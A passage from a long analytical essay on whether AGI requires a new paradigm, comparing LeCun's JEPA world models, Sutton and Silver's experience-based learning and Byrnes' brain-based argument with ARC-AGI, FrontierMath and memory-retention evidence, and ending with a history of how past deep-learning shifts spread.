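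To plan, a robot encodes its current camera image and a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that should end closest to the goal's representation. Like MuZero, it carries out only the first action before planning again. But MuZero learned from game rewards, whereas a JEPA can learn most of what it needs from video without rewards.

V-JEPA 2, which has 1.2 billion weights, is the best-known test. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). It operated robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data, and completed between 65% and 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is a good result for so little robot data, although the tasks were short and the laboratories controlled.

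More recent work aims at longer plans. H-JEPA, which LeCun, Balestriero and three colleagues presented in October 2026, stacks several of these models. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become subgoals for the one below. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single model that learns both to propose actions and to predict their results. It succeeded at 89.7% of tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and at 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%.

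There is also a theorem about when such a model learns the real structure of its world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider worlds in which hidden variables, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, change according to

z′ = rz + √(1 − r²) η

where r is between 0 and 1 and η is Gaussian noise. Each variable keeps part of its old value and gets a random push. In such a world, LeJEPA's ideal solution recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. A planner that uses the recovered variables then picks the same actions as one that knows the true ones, provided that rotating the variables does not change the planner's costs. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls that condition strong. A robot that had to keep one particular joint still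 would violate it.

The proof also requires data that cover the world evenly. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the model recovered them with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, R² never rose above 0.5. This complicates combining LeCun's programme with that of Sutton and Silver, whose agents would learn mainly while pursuing goals.

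LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has shown little work of its own. When it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, it had no product or research result, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and Klindt and colleagues list two universities and a biology laboratory as their affiliations. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and a co-author of H-JEPA, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

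LeCun would keep most of deep learning. JEPAs are deep networks, often transformers, and they learn by gradient descent (small weight changes that reduce an error) on ordinary AI chips. He would drop the prediction of tokens and pixels, but others who want world models disagree. PAN 2, which Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026, also predicts changes in an internal representation, but then turns its predictions back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that this lets people check the predictions against what happens. World models could therefore prove essential even if LeCun's design fails.

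### Learning from experience

In their April 2025 paper "Era of Experience", Sutton and Silver say they want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, instead of from human text. They predict that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

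Proponents of this view argue, in part, that a system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. A language model trained only on texts from before Newton would explain motion as people did then. It would have to run experiments to find out that those explanations were wrong.

Their agents would also get rewards from measurements instead of human ratings. A health agent, for example, might learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each one counted. An agent could then earn rewards for ideas that no expert would have approved, because the reward would not depend on a human rater recognising the idea as good.

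In an interview quoted by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. His best evidence comes from Go. Silver led the development of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and beat that version 100 games to 0.

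Go suits this method unusually well. Every game ends with a winner, a computer can play millions of games, and an opponent of equal skill is always available. Outside games, an agent that starts with no prior knowledge may never come across a reward to learn from. If a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row and each offers 10 options, random choices succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

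Two of DeepMind's own systems needed human data to get past this problem. AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play in the video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate recorded human games. AlphaProof started with a network pretrained on human-written code and mathematics. Both are arguably better evidence for the hybrid path than for starting from scratch.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) describes its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large human datasets, and notes that the company had no established commercial product. In June it agreed to use Google Cloud's Nvidia chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September it added six "cofounders",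 three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, led the most relevant recent experiment while he and Silver were still at DeepMind. They and their colleagues published it in Nature in 2025. They had a program discover a reinforcement learning rule from the experience of many agents, rather than writing the rule by hand. Agents that used this rule outscored those with hand-written rules on a standard set of Atari games. This is evidence that machines can improve how they learn, so far in simulated worlds with clear scores.

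Silver would keep deep networks and the chips they run on but replace human text as the main source of knowledge, while Sutton wants to change much more.

### Sutton's OaK proposal

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and thinks it needs a thorough reworking.

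He starts from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis: the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and has to keep changing as the agent meets new situations. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning is adaptation that never ends, rather than a search for the best solution.

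Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as walking to the kitchen. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the system learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. Consider a delivery robot in an office building:

1. It constructs a feature, a signal that sums up something about its situation, such as whether the door in front of it is open.
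2. It sets itself a subtask based on that feature, to get the door open without wasting too much time or battery.
3. It learns an option that does this, by trial and error.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards and what the effort will have cost.
5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as a single move.

The robot can then build further features on this one. It keeps the feature if planning with the option proves useful, and otherwise discards it to free up space.

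Each weight in OaK also has its own learning rate, which controls how far the weight moves after an error. In a method Sutton published in 1992, the learning rate grows when recent corrections to the weight are in the same direction, which suggests the weight is changing too slowly, and shrinks when they alternate. The robot should soon settle on an estimate of its own width but keep updating its estimate of how busy the corridor is.

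No one has yet built a complete OaK agent that does anything impressive. The blogger galtay, who summarised Sutton's 2025 talk on the design, thought the ideas were exciting but not fully worked out. The best experimental support is for one component. In a 2024 Nature paper, Sutton and colleagues trained an ordinary deep network on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a simple linear model's. Their alternative, continual backpropagation, prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units.

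According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers the loss of old knowledge "totally curable" with the ideas behind that method. But the Nature experiments give little support for that claim, because they tested whether a network could keep learning new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones.

Sutton and Silver, who wrote their paper together, also differ over simulation. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", and Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. Silver's greatest successes came from systems that stored simulated games and trained on them repeatedly. If the big world hypothesis is right, those successes are weak evidence of how well such methods would work in the real world. Oak Lab's long-term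 target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

### The argument from the cortex

Byrnes bases his case on the brain. The human cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He thinks it starts as a fairly uniform learning algorithm with random settings. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes, so it cannot contain much of what an adult knows. Our brains have also had little time to evolve away from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented science and space travel, though life on the African savannah hardly prepared them for either. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, and that AI researchers have not found it.

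The brain learns from much less text than a language model. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and the K2 Team trained its largest model on about 150,000 times as many tokens. If the cortex starts out as random as Byrnes thinks, Amodei cannot explain the gap by appealing to evolution.

A 'compact' design, however, does not distinguish the brain from current AI systems. The genome corresponds to the program that trains a network, not to the trained weights, and a program that trains a transformer is also short. A genome of 750 megabytes could also encode a very complicated algorithm. The cortex may depend on complicated details of cell biology and development, and on older parts of the brain that supply its goals and help it choose actions.

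One critic of Byrnes thinks language models lack those older parts. On this view, the cortex builds a huge predictive model, roughly as a transformer does. The path to AGI would then be a hybrid, a language model with something like drives and action selection attached.

Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their ability from copying human text, which quickly brings them close to what people already know but gives them no good way to go much further. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained from random weights on data that contained no language would not create one.

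A 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel complicates the contrast. They trained small neural networks to cooperate in a simple simulated world, and the networks developed a vocabulary of symbols they could combine. A network can therefore develop a rudimentary language without examples if its training rewards communication. This suggests that the problem is what language models are trained to do, not neural networks as such, which is closer to Silver's diagnosis than to Byrnes'.

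Byrnes expects the replacement to be a brain-like form of reinforcement learning in which the agent learns a world model and plans with it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, with about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. This is one reason he expects a sudden takeoff. A critic objects that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between its cells), which at one byte each would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. Byrnes' guess can be right only if most synapses store much less useful information than a network's weights do.

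His programme would keep less of today's training methods than the other two, and it has produced no working system. He acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toys. He also declines to publish some of his reasons for thinking that language models will fall short, because he worries about helping someone build the alternative before anyone knows how to make it safe. That is responsible if he is right, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging his view.

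His prediction is at least clearer than it used to be. He once said that language models would "plateau", but in June 2026 he regretted the word. He pointed out that chess programs improve with every version and are still not going to take over the world. Better scores in coding or mathematics would therefore not refute his prediction, but it would be refuted if a language model founded a company and took it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

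### Replies to all three

Critics of the new-paradigm view note that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, roughly match it without clearly beating it. They argue that if very different architectures perform about equally well, most of the gains must come from scale, and a much better method may not exist.

But these designs differ only in architecture. They all learn to predict the next token, from the same kind of text, by gradient descent, and those are the features that LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes want to change. The results would look the same if next-token prediction were limiting them all. Lambert's hybrid model also shows that architecture can still bring gains, though they are far smaller than the thousandfold saving that Byrnes expects.

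The reply about reinforcement learning is more damaging, because Byrnes' ceiling applies to a system that only imitates, whereas a model trained on checkable tasks can find solutions that no person has written down. Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output, but AlphaProof did not need to do so because the proof assistant Lean checked its proofs.

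Researchers still dispute how far this training goes beyond imitation. In a 2025 study led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University, models trained with checkable rewards were more likely than the original models to solve a problem in one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts. The training seemed to make models better at finding answers they could already produce. In the same year, a team at Nvidia found that longer training could produce solutions the original model never reached. Both studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

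If reinforcement learning keeps extending what models can do, that would support Silver's claim that experience matters more than human data. It would also weaken his case for a new paradigm, because developers could stay within the current one by keeping the pretrained network and gradually giving it more experience. His case also depends on the claim that starting from human text does lasting harm. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for that in Go, but nobody has shown it for science or business.

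Paul Christiano and others who expect gradual progress raise a different objection. If a far better learning algorithm existed, a weaker or incomplete version would probably already be useful, and companies would be investing in it. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas arrive late. People carried heavy suitcases for decades before anyone put wheels on them, and Judea Pearl published a basic method for reasoning about probabilities only in 1982, though computers could have run it in the 1960s. He adds that a half-finished rival would attract little notice today because language models already do so much. A system that learns from scratch, as AlphaZero did, might look useless until shortly before it surpassed people.

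AlphaZero is a poor example for him, because anyone following the field could see self-play improving before it appeared. TD-Gammon taught itself to play backgammon at close to the level of the best players in the early 1990s, and AlphaGo beat a world champion more than a year before AlphaZero. The objection also affects the three programmes differently. LeCun can point to robot results that are weak but improving, and Silver to a long record in games. Byrnes has no precursor to show, so his algorithm, if it exists, is probably either a long way off or much harder to foresee than earlier advances were.

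## Whether the abilities said to be missing yield to scale

Critics of the current paradigm say that its models fail on unfamiliar problems, need far too many examples and retain nothing new after training ends. Test scores since 2024 have overturned the first complaint, at least for puzzles, games and mathematics. But higher scores favour the current paradigm over a hybrid only if scaling alone produced them. If developers had to add a training stage or a new component, the hybrid view also predicted the improvement.

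### From puzzles to games

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that memorised answers would be useless. In a made-up example, each of three input grids contains several blue shapes, and the matching output shows only the tallest one, in red. The solver has to apply the same rule to a fourth grid. Real grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

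The test has three versions. Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, released the other two. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, which raised the average human solving time from about 30 seconds to five minutes, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Plain scaling did little for ARC-AGI-1. Developers scaled up base models (pretrained networks without later reasoning training) more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet's team, reports that the best score by any method was still only about 34%. Language models alone did much worse. Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at 5% in a statement quoted by Willison (2024).

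Two changes raised the scores in 2024. Contestants reached 53.5% by adding test-time training. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training. The model's gain came from a new training stage that taught it to reason at length, and more computation helped only after that stage. In March 2026, the foundation reported that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

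Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. Around the benchmark's launch in March 2025, eWeek reported scores of 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24% by combining software-generated practice puzzles with test-time training. In December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% with systems that run offline, and that the best had scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

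ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, all of which the player has to discover by exploring.

The score for each level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the AI's, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten testers finished it, so "solvable by people" doesn't mean that most people solve it.

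| Test | Typical human time | Early model scores | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a puzzle | 0% (GPT-3), 5% (GPT-4o) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 5 minutes a puzzle | 0.3% (DeepSeek-R1), 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Up to about 20 minutes a game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares all three records.

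Some of the progress on the first two tests probably came from practice. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes models have absorbed a great deal of ARC material, whether or not their developers intended it. In one of the foundation's checks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

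On the November list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. The list doesn't give the software setup for each run, which could account for some of this gap. Even so, high scores on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are now a poor guide to how a model will do when it has to explore.

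### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another on the same private set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference was the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and determines what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

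OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. In July, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

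Memory explains the gap between Astra's scores in two harnesses, but most of the progress since Sol came from a better model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the official Standard harness. The headline goes too far, because with similar memory settings in July, Sol reached only 38.3%, on games that the foundation made easier than the private ones. In the official harness, the private score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

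The Provider Adapter also gives the model no advice about the games. Some harnesses do, but their benefits can be very narrow. With a harness that researchers designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. By contrast, OpenAI uses its two memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. These settings were part of the current paradigm by late 2026, so a forecaster starting from that date has no reason to count them as a new component.

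In response to OpenAI's July experiment, ARC Prize said that fair comparisons require a standardised setup without company-specific settings, The Decoder reported. It now publishes both a Standard score, which is better for comparing companies' models, and a Provider Adapter score, which allows those settings and is better for judging what a customer could get the system to do.

Astra, an ordinary model, could build a usable world model of these games as it played, without needing one built separately. In its notes, Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to predict the patrols in the maze and checked the predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world,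 and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

It is harder to say why Astra did so much better than Sol. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Developers could also have trained models on similar games in the five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which limits how much such training would help but doesn't make it useless.

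Sarma and colleagues would count strong performance on unfamiliar problems in favour of continuation, and Astra's performance is the best example so far. It is good evidence that this kind of problem did not require a new paradigm. It is weak evidence for scaling alone, because the jump from base models to reasoning models came from a new training stage, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the causes of the later jump.

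### Originality in mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, tests much more specialised knowledge. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98%, on a version that Epoch had corrected after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

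Every Tier 4 problem had a known answer when it entered the benchmark, so a high score could come from skilful use of known methods. Open problems are a better test of originality. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, the cycle double cover conjecture. It concerns networks of points and lines in which removing one line never splits the network into more pieces. The conjecture is that one can always choose closed loops that together cover each line exactly twice. On a cube, the borders of the six faces do this, because every edge belongs to two faces. Mathematicians had looked for a general proof since the 1970s.

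Genewein and colleagues list further results from 2026, some of them tentative. They include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The list also has "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes a claimed proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

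The last two claims come with proofs in Lean, but mathematicians still have to check that each formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October, but warned that those without a formal proof could contain errors. The most famous claims deserve much less weight in a forecast than the FrontierMath scores until specialists have examined them.

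If even a few of these results hold up, language models can produce mathematics that nobody had written down. But mathematics suits them unusually well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. The paper adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

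That last claim is too strong. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people were asked which cards they must turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, and fewer than one in ten chose correctly. When later researchers presented the same logical problem as checking for underage drinkers, about three-quarters chose correctly. People, too, reason better about things they know, although they need far less practice in a new field than a model does.

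Most of the mathematical progress probably depends on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a training stage that base models lack. Developers haven't published what their base models could do on these problems with the same amount of computation. People also chose which famous conjectures to attack, so none of these results demonstrates the kind of originality needed to pick a question nobody has asked and be right that it was worth asking.

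### Learning from few examples

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learns from less experience than people do. In the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

The count of actions also starts when the game does, so it leaves out the earlier experience that Chollet's definition of intelligence includes. The K2 Team trained its language model on 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 100,000 times the 100 million or so words that a 13-year-old has heard or read. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so the word count exaggerates the difference, but it's hard to see how those could account for a gap that large.

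Bigger models alone won't close this gap if the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues is right. It predicts a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 320 billion tokens. This reduces the text needed by a factor of only about 4.4, and the model still needs some 2,500 times as much as the child.

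But the equation describes one training recipe, and better recipes use data more efficiently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University studied how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. Making the model larger and repeating the data eventually made it worse, because it began to memorise the data. They fixed this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, and then combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this approach needed about a fifth as much data as their baseline.

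The BabyLM challenge limits contestants to 100 million words or fewer. In 2023, the winning models did better on its tests, many of them on grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. Clever training can therefore extract a lot of grammar from the amount of language a child encounters, but grammar is a small part of what a 13-year-old knows. The organisers of the 2024 contest found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher even though the amount of text was fixed, so scaling does help with data efficiency when the training method can make use of it.

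Small experiments on puzzles and games support changes in method even more strongly. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model was trained only on ARC puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles, while GPT-4o, trained on much of the web, solved 5% of a different set. Vakde's result is self-reported, and his model can only solve ARC puzzles.

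EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of DeepMind's MuZero, did better than human testers on a typical Atari game after two hours of play. An influential system from 2015 had needed more than a month to get comparable results. EfficientZero's improvement came from changing how it learned its world model, not from scaling it up.

After training on vast amounts of data, models can pick up a new task from very few examples, and specialised systems can learn narrow tasks from scratch with little data. No system learns a language, everyday physics and a great many skills from one childhood's worth of experience, as a child does. This gap may not matter for transformative AI if developers keep finding enough data. It matters most for work that leaves few records to learn from, such as running a new kind of laboratory.

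### Retaining what is learned

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, compares AI models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, but both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories.

Two and a half years of scaling and the arrival of reasoning models therefore made no measurable difference to retention. This is to be expected, because a model with fixed weights cannot store anything new in them, however large it is. The score of zero also depends partly on how retention is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and searchable notes as workarounds for the missing ability, but an employer might care only whether the work gets done.

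Astra's two scores show how much such workarounds can achieve within a single task. Better memory raised its score by 37 points without any change to the weights. But the memory covered only one game, which a person usually finishes in minutes, and Astra began the next game with a blank record.

Across many tasks, the evidence is less encouraging. In the 2026 experiments with agents that save notes, Mistral Large with a memory store beat the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 without one, so adding memory helped more than switching to the stronger model. But the comparison covers only 23 tasks, and both models failed most of the time. The attempts to write facts into the weights of Qwen3 models were no more successful.

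The evidence for the hybrid view is strongest on retention. Larger models make better use of the information in their context, but every improvement in retaining that information has come from added software or altered weights. Whether notes in ordinary files count as a "substantial" addition depends partly on how the word is defined. Lasting weight updates that preserve old skills would clearly count, and nobody has shown them working at scale.

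### The sceptics' record

| Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it (LeCun, 2022) | Failed by 2023 |
| Scaling up pretraining alone will not solve ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet) | Stands |
| AI will need many more actions than people in unfamiliar games (ARC Prize, before March 2026) | Failed in September 2026 |
| Generative AI cannot make real discoveries, because it cannot evaluate its own output (Sutton, 2026) | In serious doubt, pending checks of the mathematics |
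| Lack of on-the-job learning will keep AI from automating most white-collar work for years (Patel, 2025) | Stands so far |

LeCun's failed prediction is the best evidence here for plain scaling. He argued that a language model could not learn something so obvious because no text explains it. Larger models learned it anyway, before developers added reasoning training. Chollet's claim about pretraining, by contrast, has held, since scaling base models by four orders of magnitude barely changed their scores.

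ARC Prize reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually finishes about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected even an AI that solved its games to explore much more than a person. Sceptics outside the foundation also read too much into low scores. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% result "scandalous". Less than two months later, Astra scored eight times as high in ARC Prize's own harness.

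A low score on a new benchmark has become weak evidence that an ability is out of reach, especially if models have never trained on anything like the task. Patel's claim is better founded because it identifies something that fixed weights prevent, and a higher score on a short test wouldn't refute it. ARC Prize says in its analysis of the 2025 contest that AGI still needs new ideas. That view hasn't been refuted either, but it is too vague to refute.

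### Tests that would settle each ability

To test whether scale helps with unfamiliar problems, a developer could train several base models that differ only in compute, then give each the same reasoning training and harness. After training ended, outsiders would invent a new kind of game and test the models on it. If scores rose steadily with compute, that would favour plain scaling. If they were flat but jumped when the developer changed the reasoning training, the gain would come from that new training stage.

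A rougher version may be possible with existing models. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as though the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If game scores rose sharply between two models with nearly the same perplexity, better pretraining could hardly be the cause.

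A test of data efficiency needs a subject that no model has trained on. Linguists could invent a language with its own grammar and write a short textbook, which both people and models would study one lesson at a time. Researchers would count how many examples each needed to translate new sentences correctly and, most importantly, measure how that number changes with model size. They could also test learning from scratch by training models of increasing size on the same 100 million words and comparing them with 13-year-olds on general knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar.

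A test of retention has to last for months. Researchers could teach a system one laboratory's procedures, a few each week for half a year, and regularly test it in fresh sessions on everything taught so far. They would compare three systems with the same total computing budget: a model that keeps notes, a much larger model with the same notes, and the smaller model with lasting weight updates. If the larger model did as well as the model with weight updates, scaling would be enough for this ability. If only the updated model still followed the first month's procedures in the sixth month, the current paradigm would need lasting weight updates.

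## How new paradigms have arrived and how fast they scaled

Earlier shifts in deep learning took about 3 to 25 years to go from first results to general use. The time depended mostly on how many of the new method's prerequisites already existed.

### From idea to general use

Backpropagation took the longest to be widely adopted. It calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust every layer. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs had used it to train a network to read handwritten digits. But most computer vision researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

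AlexNet's developers had 1.2 million labelled photographs, while LeCun's team had about 7,000 digits. AlexNet's developers also had two gaming graphics cards, which trained the network in less than a week. Researchers spent some of the 26 years finding better ways to train networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network with modern training techniques and cut its error rate by 60% without enlarging it.

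The transformer spread faster. Researchers at Google introduced it in June 2017 as a translation system, when suitable chips and plenty of web text were already available. OpenAI used it for GPT-1 a year later. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a large enough version could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the original transformer paper.

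Reasoning models went from research to product even faster. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised a base model's accuracy on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Google and Anthropic had reasoning models on the market by the end of February, and in August OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users access to one as part of GPT-5.

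| Shift | First results | Breakthrough | General use | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks trained by backpropagation | 1986–1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Mid-2010s | Too little data and computing power |
| Transformers | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Graphics chips and web text |
| Reinforcement-learned reasoning | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2025 | Chips, text and strong pretrained models |

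Later advances spread faster, but they were also smaller changes. Reasoning models count as a continuation of the current paradigm, so they are a good guide to how fast an addition to today's models could spread, but not to how fast a replacement could.

All three cases are also successes, and the table leaves out ideas that have not yet been adopted. The starting dates are debatable too. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, which would make its wait 42 years. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a memory of what it has read, dates from 1997, but Google Translate did not adopt it until 2016. If the next paradigm has already been published, as LeCun and Sutton believe, part of its wait may be over.

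### Where the efficiency gains came from

Dates show how fast a method spread, but not how much it improved on the one before. Ho and colleagues tried to measure improvement in language models separately from the growth in computing power. They collected text-prediction scores for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which each weight and each token becomes more useful every year:

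L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

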